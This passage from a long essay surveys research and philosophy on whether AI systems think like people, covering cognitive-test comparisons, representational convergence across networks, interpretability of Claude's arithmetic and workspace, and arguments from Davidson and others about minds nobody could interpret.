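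Tests of conditional sentences also suggest that people add more to what they read than models do. Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared 25 models with 313 people in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. Suppose Mary promised Paul €50 if he mowed the lawn, and he didn't mow it. People usually conclude that he didn't get the money, although strictly the promise leaves that open. When Mary says "There is pizza in the oven if John is hungry", people conclude that there is pizza whether he is hungry or not. Some models kept to the strict logic of "if" and ignored these inferences. Others applied a single reading to every sentence. Neither a model's architecture nor special training for reasoning predicted how well it did.

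A rule-bound model can still be inconsistent in the way people are. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) tested two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on a problem about a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. The models estimated how likely each was to be the doctor, then revised the estimate after learning that one of them had recently performed surgery. Their estimates came close to what probability theory requires, as people's did in an earlier study by Cao and colleagues. But the models were more rigid than people, and in almost every trial they put the chance of a nurse performing surgery at exactly 0%.

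Vitali and Banaji then asked the models to judge someone else who had reasoned the same way. People tend to condemn such a person as sexist, even though their own estimates follow the same logic, and the models condemned the person even more strongly. The models may have learned this from human text, or from post-training that taught them to object to stereotypes. Testing base models could help separate these explanations, but Vitali and Banaji tested only finished assistants.

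### Whether stronger models become less human-like

These findings can seem to conflict. Post-training moves newer Qwen models further from human responses than it moved older ones, and the most accurate models in Studdiford and Lupyan's study resembled people less than Gemma 4 12B did. But in CogGym, larger models matched people better.

Part of the explanation is that the studies make different comparisons. Binz and colleagues compare a model with its own base model, while Wu and colleagues compare finished models of different sizes and ages. For example, on a scale of human-likeness, an early base model might score 60 and lose 1 point in post-training, while a later one might score 70 and lose 5. The later assistant, at 65, would still be more like people than the earlier one, at 59, despite losing more in post-training. A growing loss might also help explain why newer models did no better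 than older ones of the same size on text in CogGym, although nobody has tested this.

The studies also measure similarity to people differently. Binz and colleagues score the probability a model gives to each person's response, so a model loses points for being too confident. Wu and colleagues' R² depends only on how strongly the model's averages correlate with people's, so a model that exaggerates every human tendency can still score well.

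How closely a model resembles people also depends on the kind of task. If questions have right answers, a model that does better than people must differ from them on at least some of the questions they get wrong. A weak model may become more human-like as it approaches human accuracy, and less so once it has passed it. Questions of blame or meaning have no answer key that would move a stronger model away from human answers, though the preferences of the people who rate its answers may still do so. The causal task is somewhere in between. It has no correct number, but it does have rules about how a reasoner's judgments should fit together, and most models followed these more strictly than people do.

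Wu and colleagues looked for signs that superhuman models are less human-like and found none. But only 11 of their experiments included accuracy figures. In those, people averaged 79% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 73%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model behaved most like people where its accuracy was highest relative to theirs. This is expected of a model that is still catching up with people, so it is weak evidence about models that have surpassed them.

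An AGI would probably be at least as accurate as people on most questions that have right answers, so it would share fewer of their mistakes. Its remaining mistakes might still fall on the problems that people find hardest, but the weaker match for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1 gives little support for that. On other questions, how closely it resembled people would depend more on how its developers trained it. Centaur shows that developers can train a model to respond more as people do. Psychologists who want stand-ins for human participants have a reason to build such models, but a company selling an assistant has little reason to make it reproduce human mistakes.

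## What the insides of the models show

Researchers have to look at the numbers inside a model to find out whether its concepts and procedures, and not only its answers, resemble ours. They usually study concepts by asking which inputs the model represents as similar. They study procedures by tracing how some of the numbers depend on others, then changing a few to see whether the answer changes.

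### Shared neighbours

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks come to represent things in increasingly similar ways as they grow larger and more capable, even if one has learned only from photographs and another only from text. Both kinds of data describe the same world, and the hypothesis is that the networks are converging on one statistical model of that world. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the world only from shadows on a wall; the photographs and text correspond to the shadows.

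Comparing the numbers directly wouldn't work. One network may describe each input with 768 numbers and another with 4,096, in no common order. Huh and colleagues compared neighbours instead. For each input, they listed the k other inputs that a network represents most similarly, and then checked how much of the list two networks have in common:

similarity = average over all inputs of (number of shared neighbours / k)

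Suppose k is 3 and the input is a photograph of a spaniel. If its nearest neighbours are photographs a, b and c in one network and a, b and d in the other, the score for the spaniel is 2/3. To compare a vision network with a language model, Huh and colleagues gave the vision network pictures from Wikipedia and the language model the captions of those pictures.

Among 78 vision networks, those that could do more visual tasks had more similar representations. Language models that predicted text better also had representations more like those of vision networks. Huh and colleagues explain this much as Cao and Yamins would: the more tasks a network has to do, the fewer representations will work for all of them. They also note that networks that learn through different senses may never represent things in exactly the same way, since touch, for example, conveys a thing's shape but not its colour.

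Some of the apparent convergence came from the way researchers measured it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives two reasons why larger networks can seem more alike even if they are unrelated. First, many measures compare the whole pattern of similarities among inputs, and their scores rise by chance when a network uses many numbers per input and researchers test it on few inputs. Second, researchers tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers to compare and two 40-layer networks have 1,600, so larger networks have many more chances to match by luck.

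To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that each caption went with a random picture, then found the best match between layers again. They repeated this many times and set the new zero at the score that shuffled data exceeded only 5% of the time. If the new zero is 0.2, a raw score of 0.6 becomes (0.6 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2), or 0.5. If the new zero is 0.5, the same raw score becomes 0.2.

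After this correction, the measures that compare whole patterns correlated much less with the language model's capability. The correlation for the most widely used of them, centered kernel alignment (CKA), fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks increasingly agree about which things are close to each other, but not about how far apart things are. They called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student Aristotle, who wrote about relations between things.

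The agreement also extends beyond near neighbours. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) joined all 1,024 captioned pictures in their sample with the shortest possible set of links and compared which links each network produced. More capable networks agreed more about these links too, even though the links span the whole collection. Agreement fell when the distances also had to match. About 85% of it remained under a mild requirement, less than 40% under a stricter one and about 6% under a very strict one.

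The last figure sounds worse than it is, because at that setting a pair of items loses nearly two-thirds of its credit if the two networks' distances differ by 1%. A test that strict would probably find differences between two people as well. It matters more that larger models lost much of their advantage over smaller ones as the test became stricter. Two capable networks seem to place the same items next to each other but at different distances, as a street map and an underground map of the same city do with stations.

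Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suggest why. They propose that a network represents a thing roughly as a sum of a few attributes, such as furry, four-legged and tame. Good networks represent a spaniel with the same attributes, so it has similar neighbours in each network, but they weight the attributes differently, which changes the distances. Bangachev and colleagues also found that models agree more about common words than rare ones. The disagreement shrinks roughly with the square root of a word's frequency, so a word 100 times as common has about a tenth as much noise in its representation. Like the theorem about natural latents, this suggests that minds are most likely to share concepts they have plenty of evidence for.

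Even complete agreement about neighbours would not prove that two networks share a concept. One might group photographs of dogs because they show dogs, and the other because many of them show grass. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, connect this with a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If a horse in bad light produces the same internal state as a dog, why does the state mean "dog" and not "dog or badly lit horse"? Landau and Keren think the answer depends on what the rest of the system uses the state for, which similarity scores don't measure. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but rejects the Platonic explanation. It argues that representations could not converge to a statistical model of reality, because such a model is not itself a representation.

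### Comparisons with people

All these comparisons are between machines. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis et al., 2025) reviewed 25 studies that compared models with brain scans of people reading, listening or watching. Most of the studies gave the model the same material and fitted a formula that predicts brain activity from a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers. A model's "brain score" measures how accurate these predictions are.

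Language models predict brain activity, and several studies found that larger ones do so better. In one, by Antonello and colleagues, each doubling of a model's size raised its prediction score by about the same amount. But a larger model also gives the formula that predicts brain activity more numbers to work with. Lin and colleagues allowed for this by comparing trained models with untrained ones of the same size and design, and the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Hosseini and colleagues found that a model trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, already came close to the best score. Further improvement at predicting text did not raise the score.

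López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports convergence between brains and models. The evidence more firmly supports a weaker claim, that models contain much of the information the brain responds to. A weighted sum can often extract that information even from a network that organises it quite differently from the brain. Brain scores can also change independently of behaviour. Aw and colleagues found that training models to follow instructions raised their brain scores by 6% on average, although Gao and colleagues found no significant benefit when they controlled for model size. Binz and colleagues found that such training made models' answers slightly less like people's. These results are compatible because a brain score measures how a model encodes what it reads, not how it would respond.

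The studies also used ordinary stories and pictures, and systems that respond alike to those may respond differently to stranger inputs. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather and colleagues looked for such inputs in networks that recognise images or sounds. They started with random noise and adjusted it until one layer of a network responded almost exactly as it did to a real picture or recording. The network then gave the altered noise the same label as the original. People could usually recognise the result too if the layer was an early one, but most results from late layers still looked or sounded like noise to them.

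Other networks often couldn't recognise these inputs either, so networks seem to vary in which differences they ignore. Training a network to resist deliberately misleading inputs made its results easier for people to recognise, but didn't remove the gap. These were networks for perception, and language models may behave differently. Still, the experiment shows how two systems could agree about every photograph in an album but have categories with very different boundaries. For example, a network could classify as a dog an image that a person sees as static.

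### The same answer by another method

Models that represent a question similarly may answer it by different methods. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared language models from eight families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. They divided each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The average similarity between models, measured by CKA, was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. Usama and Chang conclude that models take in problems in similar ways but reason about them differently.

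The figures are weaker evidence than they look. Gröger and colleagues found that CKA, among other measures, is inflated, and Usama and Chang report it without correcting for this. They also found that untrained networks scored higher (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), so much of the early similarity may come from the shared design of transformers. A model's last layers mostly prepare its next word, so the later difference may come from the models using different words, even if they reasoned in the same way.

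Usama and Chang found that in mathematics, models were more alike on problems that most of them solved (0.89) than on the hardest problems, which most of them failed (0.76). The other subjects showed the reverse. They suggest, but haven't tested, that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work in similar ways.

Language models can add using at least one method that schools don't teach. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They replaced parts of the network with a substitute made of features, units that each respond to something a person can usually describe, such as numbers that end in 6. They worked out which features influenced which others, and checked their account by changing features in the real model.

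The model adds 36 and 59 using parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, combining "about 36" with "about 60" to get "about 92". Another works only on the last digits. Its feature for 6 plus 9, much like an entry in a memorised table, indicates that the sum ends in 5. The model then combines these results to get 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

This method does not carry a 1 from the ones to the tens. It doesn't need to, because numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so any estimate between 90 and 100 is closest to 95. Yet when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its explanation was the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

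The model probably learned this explanation from text in which people explain addition. It learned its method of adding separately, through whatever adjustments improved its predictions, and nothing in its training required the two to match. People also do things that they can't describe accurately. A fielder who catches a ball may not know how she judged where it would land, and if pressed, she might repeat something from a physics lesson. But an adult who adds on paper by carrying can watch herself do it, so in her case the school explanation is correct.

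The parts of the model's method are familiar. People also estimate sums, and most adults know without working it out that 6 plus 9 ends in 5. The model therefore seems to share some of our concepts of number but combine them in an unfamiliar way.

The model's mistakes might not reveal the difference. A clerk who forgot to carry the 1 would get 85. The model would also get 85 if its estimate slipped from 92 to 88, because 85 is the closest number to 88 that ends in 5.

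The tracing used a substitute that only approximates the real network, and Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The model they studied was from 2024, and a later one might add differently. But one clear case is enough to show that a system can learn arithmetic from human text without learning to do it as people say they do.

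### Thoughts that can be put into words

Adding numbers in one go is a quick, practised operation for a model. More deliberate reasoning may resemble human reasoning more closely, and a theory about consciousness suggests where to look for that resemblance.

According to global workspace theory, the brain consists of many specialised processes that work in parallel and unconsciously, such as those that keep us upright or pick out the edges of a face. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that many other processes can read. For example, someone who becomes aware of a smell of gas can name it, remember it and decide to open a window. The workspace holds only a little at a time, so information competes to enter it. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed a version of the theory that describes how the brain might implement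 this workspace.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues looked for something similar in Claude, mainly in Sonnet 4.5. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they calculated the change to its internal numbers that would, on average over a thousand texts, make the model more likely to produce that word then or later. This gives each word a direction, and when the numbers lean strongly in the direction for "spider", the model is ready to mention spiders if they become relevant. Only about 25 of these directions are strongly active at any moment, and together they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's internal numbers.

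The researchers asked the model to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The direction for "spider" became active, although the word was in neither the sentence nor the answer. When they replaced that direction with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Such swaps worked in 70% of 50 similar questions.

The model seems to identify the animal first and then use it to find the number of legs, as a person might. To check that the direction for "spider" didn't just contain the number 8, the researchers swapped the answers directly. This worked only in later layers than swapping the animals did.

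The researchers also measured how much these word directions affect the model's answers. Using a different method, they built a fuller representation of the unspoken concept in each of 90 questions. The word directions accounted for only 10% to 15% of the variation in that representation, but swapping that part changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when they stopped the change from spreading back into the word directions.

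Many processes in the brain are thought to have access to what is in the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the same is true of the model by replacing "France" with "China" inside it while it answered different questions. The same replacement changed its answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 192 such tests with countries, months, animals and number words, the intended answer came first in 76, or in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Countries worked best and number words worst.

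The model did some other tasks without using these directions. Given a passage in Spanish and asked to name a famous author who wrote in that language, it answered García Márquez. Replacing the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one changed its answer to Victor Hugo. But when the researchers made the same replacement and asked the model to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish. Similarly, people can follow the grammar of their own language as they speak without thinking of its name.

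The model could also keep something active while doing another task. Told to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, it represented "nine" and then "seven" as it copied. Telling it to ignore a subject made that subject more active than never mentioning it, just as people who try not to think of a white bear tend to think of one.

Gurnee and colleagues gave another Claude model, Opus 4.5, the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The numbers 21, 42 and 49 became prominent in that order as the calculation passed through the layers, the order in which a person would work them out. The study of 36 + 59 examined a single addition and found parallel paths. The two studies used different models, but their results are compatible if a model can follow the same steps as a person, in the same order, and still carry out each step in an unfamiliar way.

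The model's workspace resembles the brain's more in what it does than in how it is built. Gurnee and colleagues found no clearly separate specialised processes competing to enter it. In the brain, information also loops back, while each pass through a transformer goes only forwards. The researchers take no position on whether the model has experiences.

The method also favours human concepts, because it can only find concepts that match single entries in the model's vocabulary. It would miss any concept that people have no word for. The questions also had missing steps with ordinary names, such as "spider". The swaps are good evidence that the model reasons with some of our concepts, but they can't rule out that it uses others too.

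### Likeness and its source

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a workspace is useful because the model can store a result once and many later computations can read it. If so, other minds that reason in several steps might develop one for the same reason, as we would expect from Minsky's principle of economics. But the model may instead have a workspace because it learned from human writing, which mostly records thoughts that people could put into words. Representing such thoughts helps a network predict writing, and it might not help a mind that learned from something else.

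The same doubt applies to the agreement between vision networks and language models. People chose what to photograph and what to say in the captions, so the networks may have learned what interests people as well as how the world is divided up. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) tested networks that learn to predict how an environment changes, and reports that they too tend towards shared representations of the same environment, although their architecture limits how far they agree. That makes it less likely that captions explain all the convergence, but people still designed these networks and chose their training data.

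Even if many models trained on human data resemble us, they might do so only because they learned from us, so they can't show what all minds share. Their differences from us are more informative. If a model that learned from our explanations of addition still adds in another way, then a mind can add competently without carrying the 1. A general system that learned without human data, like the one Ineffable Intelligence hopes to build, would be a much better test of what all minds share.

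## The view that a mind nobody could interpret would not be a mind

Researchers would have to recognise such a system as having a mind before they could learn from it what all minds share. Some philosophers think this limits how strange a mind can be. They argue that if nobody could make sense of something as believing, wanting or meaning anything, it would have no mind at all, rather than a mind beyond our understanding.

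People argued about this long before computers, with God as the example. In Part IV of David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779), a character called Demea maintains that God's mind is nothing like ours. He says that a human mind consists of many faculties, passions and ideas, with new ones constantly replacing the old, whereas God has no parts, never changes, and sees past, present and future in one act. Even God's love and hatred, he says, are a single operation. Another character, Cleanthes, answers that a being like that would have no thought, reason or will, and "is no mind at all".

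Cleanthes argues that if God's mind doesn't resemble ours in any way, calling it a mind tells us nothing, and Demea might as well join the sceptics who say that the first cause of everything is unknown. He also claims that a mind must have distinct thoughts that follow one another. That requirement would rule out Demea's God as a mind no matter how clever we were, but it wouldn't rule out many machines, since a computer does one thing after another.

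Cleanthes allows that God has powers and attributes we can't comprehend, and asks only that our ideas of God be right as far as they go. A third character, Philo, objects that by this standard nearly every orthodox theologian is an atheist. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume*, most interpreters think Philo speaks for Hume, so we shouldn't assume that Hume agreed with Cleanthes.

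### Beings with a contrary logic

In 1893 the German logician Gottlob Frege imagined beings whose laws of thought contradicted ours. He was attacking the view that logic describes how people happen to think. Someone who held that view could say only that one set of laws was valid for those beings and another for us. Frege thought the laws of logic set out how anyone must think to reach the truth. On his view the beings would be wrong, and he said he would call their thinking a new kind of madness.

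To be wrong, though, the beings must have thoughts. The philosopher James Conant has argued that granting them thoughts fits badly with Frege's own belief that logic is essential to thinking. If nothing counts as a thought unless it largely obeys logic, Frege has only put together words that seem to describe possible beings. The dispute continues in *The Logical Alien* (2020), a collection of more than a thousand pages on Conant and his critics. Spinelli, in *Sofia Miguens (Ed.): The Logical Alien*, calls the collection excellent but very complex.

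Suppose the beings seem to tell us that a bridge is open and also that it is closed. Whether they drive across it or turn back would suggest which they believe. We would probably decide that we had mistranslated them, and that their word for "closed" meant something like "closed to lorries". People do contradict themselves, but we can tell because most of what they say makes sense. If the beings contradicted themselves about everything, we would have no reason to say they believed one thing rather than another.

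### Davidson's argument

Davidson extended this kind of reasoning from logic to concepts in general. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he argued against the idea that different peoples or periods might have different conceptual schemes, or ways of organising experience, so that the beliefs of one had no counterparts in another. He noted that people who believe in such schemes have little trouble describing them. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, for example, claimed that Hopi and English could not be "calibrated", then used English to explain what Hopi sentences meant.

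Davidson's argument begins by identifying conceptual schemes with languages. Speakers of two languages share a scheme if each language can be translated into the other, so people with a completely different scheme would speak a language we couldn't translate at all. One quick argument against this possibility is that any evidence that we can't interpret an activity in our language is also evidence that the activity isn't speech. Davidson agreed that no language could be untranslatable, but he thought this quick argument only asserted it.

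Davidson also considered how an untranslatable language might seem possible. Suppose we can translate Saturnian and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. A little is lost at each step, and the losses could add up over a long chain of languages. If each translation preserved 90% of sentences, only about 12% would remain after 20 translations. Davidson asked how we would know that the Saturnian was translating Plutonian. If she seemed to tell us so, we would have to wonder whether we had understood her correctly.

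There could be other evidence, however. Suppose that after listening to a Plutonian, the Saturnian always knows where the next Plutonian ship will land. It would be reasonable to think that the Plutonian had told her. Davidson could reply that we would then know what some Plutonian sentences were about, and so would have begun to interpret them. But if knowing that much is enough for interpretation, interpreting a language requires much less than translating it.

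Davidson then looked for a way to tell, without relying on translation, whether something is a language. Believers in conceptual schemes tend to say that a scheme either organises or fits the world or experience. Organising something means arranging its parts. We can organise a closet by arranging the shoes and shirts in it, but it's hard to see how we could organise just the closet. Two languages that organise the same world differently must therefore have many of the same things to arrange, and we can use those things to explain how the languages differ. Experience also has to come in pieces, such as stubbing a toe or feeling warm, and a language that organised those would be very like ours.

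Only whole sentences, or theories, fit experience. Davidson argued that a theory which fits all possible evidence is a true theory, so the word "fit" adds nothing to the word "true". An alien scheme would then be a language that was largely true but that we couldn't translate.

Davidson thought that this makes no sense, because we don't understand truth apart from translation. He relied on a condition that the logician Alfred Tarski had set for any theory of truth. For every sentence of a language, the theory must imply a statement like one of these:

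- "Snow is white" is true in English if and only if snow is white.
- "Schnee ist weiß" is true in German if and only if snow is white.

The last three words of the second statement translate the German sentence. If we couldn't translate Plutonian, we would have nothing to put there.

This step is doubtful, because Tarski's condition is a test of a theory of truth for a language we can already translate. It doesn't follow that a language we can't translate has no true sentences. Thomas Nagel objected that what exists doesn't depend on what we can think about.

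### Partial failure and charity

Davidson's argument about partial failure is better, because it relies on how people come to understand one another. Suppose a ketch sails past and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." A ketch and a yawl differ in where the smaller mast stands. Your friend may have misjudged the mast's position, or he may use the word "yawl" for what you call a ketch. If he has good eyesight and a clear view, he probably uses the word differently.

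When you first try to interpret a stranger, you know only that she accepts certain sentences as true. Which sentences she accepts depends on both what she means by them and what she believes, so you can't work out either without assuming something about the other. You have to start by assuming that she believes roughly what you would believe in her place, which Davidson calls the principle of charity. She can still be wrong about some things, but you can identify her mistakes only after you have made sense of most of what she says.

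If you still can't translate part of a speaker's language, you can say either that she has different concepts or that she has different beliefs, and Davidson held that nothing would force you to choose one over the other. A partial failure of translation therefore doesn't make clear sense of the idea of a different conceptual scheme. Davidson also thought that if we can't make sense of schemes being different, we can't make sense of their being the same, so he did not conclude that everybody has the same scheme.

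Goldberg (2012), in *Davidson, Dualism, and Truth*, finds this last move unconvincing. We can speak of all the ways the world could logically be, even with no second set to contrast with it. Likewise, Goldberg thinks that if all languages can be translated into one another, we can say their speakers share a scheme. If he is right, Davidson's argument also bears on the question of likeness, because an AGI that really used a language would share many of our concepts. It could still reason with them in its own way, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does when it adds.

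### Evidence of a mind and what makes it one

Davidson concluded in 1974 that we could never have good grounds for saying that other people's concepts or beliefs differed radically from ours. A doctor without a thermometer may be in no position to judge that a patient has a slight fever, but the patient may still have one. Similarly, there could be minds with radically different concepts even if nobody could ever identify them. Davidson's conclusion is about our evidence, so it would take a further argument to show that there could be no such minds.

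Goldberg finds that argument in Davidson's later work. Davidson came to hold that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything a speaker means or believes. On this view, meaning depends on possible interpreters in the way the market price of a house depends on what possible buyers would pay. If there is no more to meaning than an interpreter could find out, then no meaning could be hidden from every interpreter.

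The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Davidson, Donald (1917–2003)* (1998) explains that this view rests on a theory about what gives beliefs their content. When a speaker says that it is raining, her remark has many causes, including clouds, drops of water and signals in her nerves. An interpreter picks out the cause he is also responding to, which is the rain. Davidson called this triangulation, and thought it helped determine what the speaker meant, as well as helping the interpreter find out.

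People who don't share this theory of meaning can still say that Davidson mistook a limit on our evidence for a limit on minds. The theory also doesn't settle who the interpreter has to be. Davidson thought that even an interpreter who knew everything would have to use charity. But such an interpreter might have concepts that no person could learn, and could use them to understand a mind that baffled us. Davidson would say that the interpreter's language must itself be translatable into ours, but someone who believes in incomprehensible minds denies this. Even if a mind that no possible being could interpret is a contradiction, as it may well be, ruling out a mind that no human could interpret would need a separate argument.

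Whether a mind can be interpreted also depends on what information the interpreter has. Sloman's mathematician without a body might never say or do anything, so nobody could interpret it from its behaviour, but it would be odd to conclude that it wasn't thinking. Someone who could examine its workings might be able to tell what it was thinking about, much as researchers found a representation of "spider" inside Claude. Davidson's examples are about speech, but his later view allows for a fully informed interpreter who can use such evidence.

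### Sentences that are neither true nor false to us

Wang (2009) argues in *On Davidson's Refutation of Conceptual Schemes and Conceptual Relativism* that Davidson refuted only the idea of a conceptual scheme as a language together with the sentences its speakers hold true. Under that idea, people with different schemes disagree about which sentences are true. Wang thinks a scheme is instead the framework of concepts that makes it possible for certain sentences to be true or false.

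Wang gives the example of a Chinese physician who says that an excess of yin in the spleen causes pain there. Wang thinks a practitioner of Western medicine wouldn't know how to judge whether this is true or false, because she doesn't use the principle it relies on, the balance between yin and yang. If many of the physician's most important sentences are like this, she can't interpret him by matching them with sentences she believes.

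A defender of Davidson could reply that the two doctors agree about a great deal. Both see the same patient, know he is in pain, and can point to where it hurts. The Western doctor could begin to learn how her colleague uses the term "too much yin" by watching when he says it, even if she never accepted the theory. The defender could also point out that Wang explains the sentence in English.

Wang also expects all human cultures to share some basic concepts, such as those for telling objects apart and recognising them later, because people evolved in similar conditions. His schemes differ in what they add to this base. So he makes a good case that people can have concepts which others can't use to make judgments, but not that there could be a mind nobody could interpret. His reason for expecting a common base wouldn't apply to a machine that didn't evolve, although a machine trained on human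 text might get the same concepts from us.

### Languages with a different structure

A language could also differ from ours in the kinds of expression it has. In *Alien Structure* (2024), the philosopher Matti Eklund argues that such alien languages are possible, and suggests that one of them might describe reality best. In a review of the book, Mahant (2025) distinguishes the alien, which our categories and language cannot adequately describe, from the merely unfamiliar, which we can study until we know it well.

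In *AI and Alien Languages*, Eklund calls a language alien only if its sentences have parts of unfamiliar kinds, or if it has something other than sentences with conditions under which they are true. A language isn't alien just because it has strange words. For example, the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are either green and observed before some future date, or blue and not observed before then. We might find a language full of such words nearly impossible to learn, but those words would still be predicates, words that describe things, as "green" does.

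A language can look strange without being alien. Its sentences might consist only of names, such as "Socrates Plato". If its speakers had agreed that putting two names together meant that they belonged to the same person, this would just mean that Socrates is Plato. The philosopher Agustín Rayo describes a better candidate for an alien language, in which a string of symbols picks out a set of ways the world could be, much as coordinates pick out a place on a map, and no symbol names or describes anything.

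Eklund sees two difficulties with such examples. It may be unclear whether the symbols represent anything and, if they do, whether they are alien in more than appearance. He still believes that alien languages are possible, even without a convincing example, because he sees no good reason why they shouldn't be and rejects the reasons others have given. Davidson wrote, for instance, that anyone who doesn't understand predication, as when we call snow white, can't understand how any sentence works. Eklund replies that Davidson based this claim only on familiar languages, and denies that Davidson's 1974 argument supports it.

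Asking "why not?" is a fair reply to someone who simply assumes that every language must be like ours, but it doesn't show that there could be a mind nobody could interpret. If we knew which possible states of the world each string in Rayo's language corresponded to, we would know when each string was true. We could then interpret its speakers to a large extent, even though their language had no names or predicates.

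A language without true sentences would be a greater problem for Davidson, because he defined an alien scheme as one that is largely true. Eklund mentions philosophers who have tried to explain meaning by what can be proved instead of what is true. But if speakers uttered a sentence only when they had a proof of it, we could begin to interpret them by looking for their proofs. Interpretation may therefore require speakers to try to meet some standard, though not necessarily truth.

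An alien language might also include everything that ours does. In *Three Kinds of Alienness*, Eklund (2024) calls one language alien relative to another if added elements give it a different structure. We could translate English into such a language but not all of that language into English. Davidson wrote that he would "neglect possible asymmetries" of this kind. This case matters most for questions about minds more capable than ours, because people could find much in common with such a mind and still miss whatever it expressed with the added elements.

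Eklund considers AI systems a plausible source of alien languages because they learn with general methods. The linguist Noam Chomsky and his followers hold that children instead learn language with an innate capacity specific to it. If they are right, a language that AI systems developed for themselves might lack the structure common to human languages. Eklund calls this speculation, and he sees no reason why a system with only general methods couldn't learn a human language.

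### Machines with contents of their own

Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, think that AI systems could mean things that no human sentence means. In one of their examples, people in a community begin to die younger, and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather data, crime reports and many other sources, and finds a crucial factor. It indicates that this factor is present in some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor might be an unknown disease, or it might be something that cuts across all our categories.

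The system might also use English words without giving them their English meanings. Cappelen and Dever say that if the system prints "Lucie is high risk", we need a further argument to show that it means that Lucie is high risk.

They offer two answers to someone who, like Davidson, insists that we could always translate. First, we might recognise a system's behaviour as intelligent and guided by beliefs and desires, yet find that none of our categories matched its own. Second, Davidson's method involves looking for beliefs, desires or rational action, but an AI system might have contents without such states.

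Neither answer provides an example of a mind that nobody could interpret. If we can tell that a system has beliefs and desires and is sorting things into groups, we have interpreted it to some extent, even if we can't say what the groups are. If a system has no beliefs, desires or anything like them, Davidson could agree that we can't interpret it and deny that it is a mind. Cappelen and Dever are writing about content, so this doesn't refute them, but neither answer refutes Davidson's claim about minds.

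They also think that people could often communicate with such a system, or come close to it. One method is to find the nearest equivalent in our own language. For example, someone who says "ouch" expresses pain but doesn't state that she is in pain. A listener who takes it to mean "I am in pain" gets something wrong, but will usually know what to do. The other method is to adopt the system's concept. We might introduce the word "gloobish" for whatever the system detects when its red light flashes. If that description is all the word means to us, we can use it in a sentence but understand no more than before. To make the system's concept our own, we would have to know what gives its outputs their meaning.

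Cappelen and Dever accept that this might be very different from what gives human words their meaning, but they don't accept just anything. In another example, Alex claims that his pet rock is saying that it's snowing. His friend Beth objects that the rock has no beliefs or intentions and follows no conventions. Alex replies that rocks get their meaning in their own way, from the positions of their quartz crystals. Cappelen and Dever think Alex owes an explanation of why those positions should amount to meaning.

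Cappelen and Dever use an AI that guides the economy to illustrate how someone might provide one. They suggest that contents exist so that we can judge how rationally a system acts and moves from one state to the next. The economic AI may not act or reason as people do, but we can judge how well it guides the economy and how well it organises itself to do so. We cannot judge the rock in this way. They therefore drop the requirement of translation but still require that we be able to see a system as doing well or badly at something.

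### Weather as a mind

Stephen Wolfram, in *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*, shows what happens without even that requirement. He imagines a spacecraft that finds swirling patterns on a distant planet. It sends out a probe and the patterns change, so it sends another, and soon the spacecraft and the patterns seem to be having a conversation. We would probably say this was only physics, although everything that happens on Earth is physics too.

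Wolfram relies on his Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that almost any system whose behaviour isn't obviously simple performs computations as sophisticated as those of any other system, including a human brain. He bases this on his study of simple programs, many of which behave in very complicated ways. The principle is a broad hypothesis rather than a theorem, but he concludes from it that the swirling patterns and the weather are both alien intelligences.

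Wolfram finds no obvious way to ascribe purposes or intentions to the weather, so if the weather is an intelligence, it is one that people can't interpret. But people who ask whether a mind could be beyond human comprehension don't mean systems like the weather. A stronger chess program beats a weaker one because it is better at achieving a goal, whereas a storm has no goal, so it can't succeed or fail. The weather also doesn't meet Shanahan's definition of intelligence, which requires a system to solve problems and attain goals.

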